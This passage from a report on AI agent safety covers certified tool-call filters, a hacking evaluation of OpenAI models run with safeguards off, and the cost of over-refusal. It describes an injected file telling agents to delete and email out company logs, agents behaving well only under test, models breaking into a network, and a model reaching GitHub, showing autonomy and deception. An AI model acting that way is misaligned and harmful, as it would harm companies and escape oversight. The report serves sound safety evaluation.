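| The chosen facts and the current action are enough to determine the chances of what happens next | An earlier step matters, but none of the facts records it |
| The state records every relevant harm as permanent | Nobody listed a particular kind of harm |
| The agent can always halt safely | Stopping halfway leaves a system broken |
| The environment responds the same way to any agent | A person gives in to a more persuasive agent |
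| Engineers know every possible outcome of a call | A tool has an undocumented effect |

Logs can provide evidence against the first assumption. Baheri and Wei found no sign that earlier states still helped to predict what came next in their simulated file system. When they deleted the fact that records whether the agent has confirmation for a change, four of the seven combinations they could test showed a problem. But a clean result doesn't prove that the facts are sufficient.

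Even small violations can raise the bound on harm substantially. If the real probabilities can vary with the agent's history by up to η, the bound rises by up to Tη/2 over T calls. (Here η limits a distance that is twice the total variation used in the simulation lemma.) For a ten-call task, η must be at most 0.002 to keep this increase within 1 percentage point.

The fourth assumption limits the kinds of harm the certificate covers. A file system deletes a file in the same way whichever model issues the command. But two agents can both call "send email" and write very different messages, so an engineer would have to include every relevant difference in the action or the state. The method therefore suits deleted files and unauthorised payments much better than manipulation.

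### How the certificates did in tests

In the sandbox, an agent had to get confirmation before changing a protected file. The logs came from a careful agent and contained no dangerous sequences. Baheri and Wei built several filters from these logs and tested each against the most harmful agent it would allow.

| Filter | State-action pairs forbidden | Could the worst agent cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
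| Treats observed frequencies as exact | 0% | Yes, always |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | 80.2% | No |
| Uses a Bayesian estimate | 8.3% | No |
| Baheri and Wei's | 4.2% | No |

The first filter gave unseen dangers a probability of zero and certified that there was no risk. Baheri and Wei's filter treated them as unknown and blocked those that could lead to harm.

They also put seven agents, six of them small language models, behind the same filter. In 39 of each agent's 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the company's logs and email them out. Without the filter, the largest model caused harm in 31 of the 39. With the filter, no agent caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. This is strong evidence against frequent failure in the sandbox, but 150 episodes without harm can rule out only failure rates above about 2% for each agent.

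The certificate holds whether or not an agent recognises a test, because its worst case already includes an agent that behaves perfectly in every test and does the most harmful permitted thing afterwards. But it holds only if the test logs describe the real tools. If a company certifies a filter in a sandbox and then connects it to a payment system that behaves differently, the coverage problem returns.

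### A hacking test with the safeguards off

Evaluators sometimes make a test harsh on purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) switches off a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one such test from December 2026, in which three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in.

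Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is at least 78%. In April, the best model had completed an easier AISI network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

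The conditions were not all pessimistic.

| Condition | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Safeguards switched off | Easier |
| No security team responding | Easier |
| Extra internal access at the start, because of a setup error | Easier than starting from outside |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No cloud systems or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to navigate |

The success rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what would happen in a real attack. The test didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection by a security team. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities, since better tools or more time might let them do more. A deployed model's risk depends not only on its abilities but also on its safeguards, its users and their targets.

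The evidence of capability is strong enough that a safety case can no longer argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is unable to carry out such an attack. A model meets one of OpenAI's criteria for "Critical" cyber risk if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support a "Critical" rating.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence in the other direction. A model's failure under conditions that favour the attacker is usually reassuring, but AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Results also vary between tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 39% of hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

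Since Astra's ability is established, the safety case for public release has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying the remaining 8.5% by the success rate on Zero Energy would not give the risk of a real attack, because the two tests used different requests, attackers can try again, and a real company may have people watching its network.

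How much pessimism is useful depends on who is making the decision. A company defending its network can't control which models attackers use or whether those models' safeguards work, so it makes sense to plan for attackers whose models have none. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by urging organisations to reassess their resilience. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs tests with the safeguards on.

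Harsh tests can carry risks of their own. Another evaluation by the AI Security Institute (AISI) was meant to measure a model's abilities, but it ran with safeguards off and internet access allowed. The model accessed the developer platform GitHub. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

### What do false alarms cost?

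Planning for the worst agent or the worst user means refusing many harmless requests. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests for security help comes from an attacker, and a safeguard refuses 91.5% of attackers' requests and 2% of all others. The safeguard refuses about 220 legitimate requests for every attack it stops. That may be worthwhile if an attack would be very damaging, but some of those 220 requests may come from people trying to fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

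Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have already met high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI responded by giving defenders it has vetted a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Treating users differently can reduce false alarms without loosening the rules for everyone, but the safety case then also depends on the vetting, and anyone who stole a vetted account would get the more permissive model.

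Filters on tool calls can similarly limit what an agent gets done, and it is hard to judge how much from the number of forbidden actions. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, a careful agent completed 99% of its tasks behind every filter, including one that forbade 80.2% of state-action pairs, because it never needed the forbidden ones. An agent with a different task might be unable to do anything behind the same filter.

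More data, used efficiently, can reduce the excess caution. On a small grid where the researchers could calculate the true risk, one filter certified a worst-case risk of 7.2% when the true risk was 0.9%, and it forbade half of the available state-action pairs. If it could have used all the logged data instead of a number of records fixed in advance, it would have forbidden only a quarter.

The harm also depends on what happens after a refusal. In the sandbox, the filter blocked a forbidden call and let the model try again, halting the task only after four refusals in a row. One of the smaller models often tried to change permissions before it had confirmation. After a refusal, it went back and got the confirmation, which raised its success rate from 3.3% without the filter to 38.7% with it. If the filter had halted the task at the first forbidden call, the model could not have corrected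 itself.
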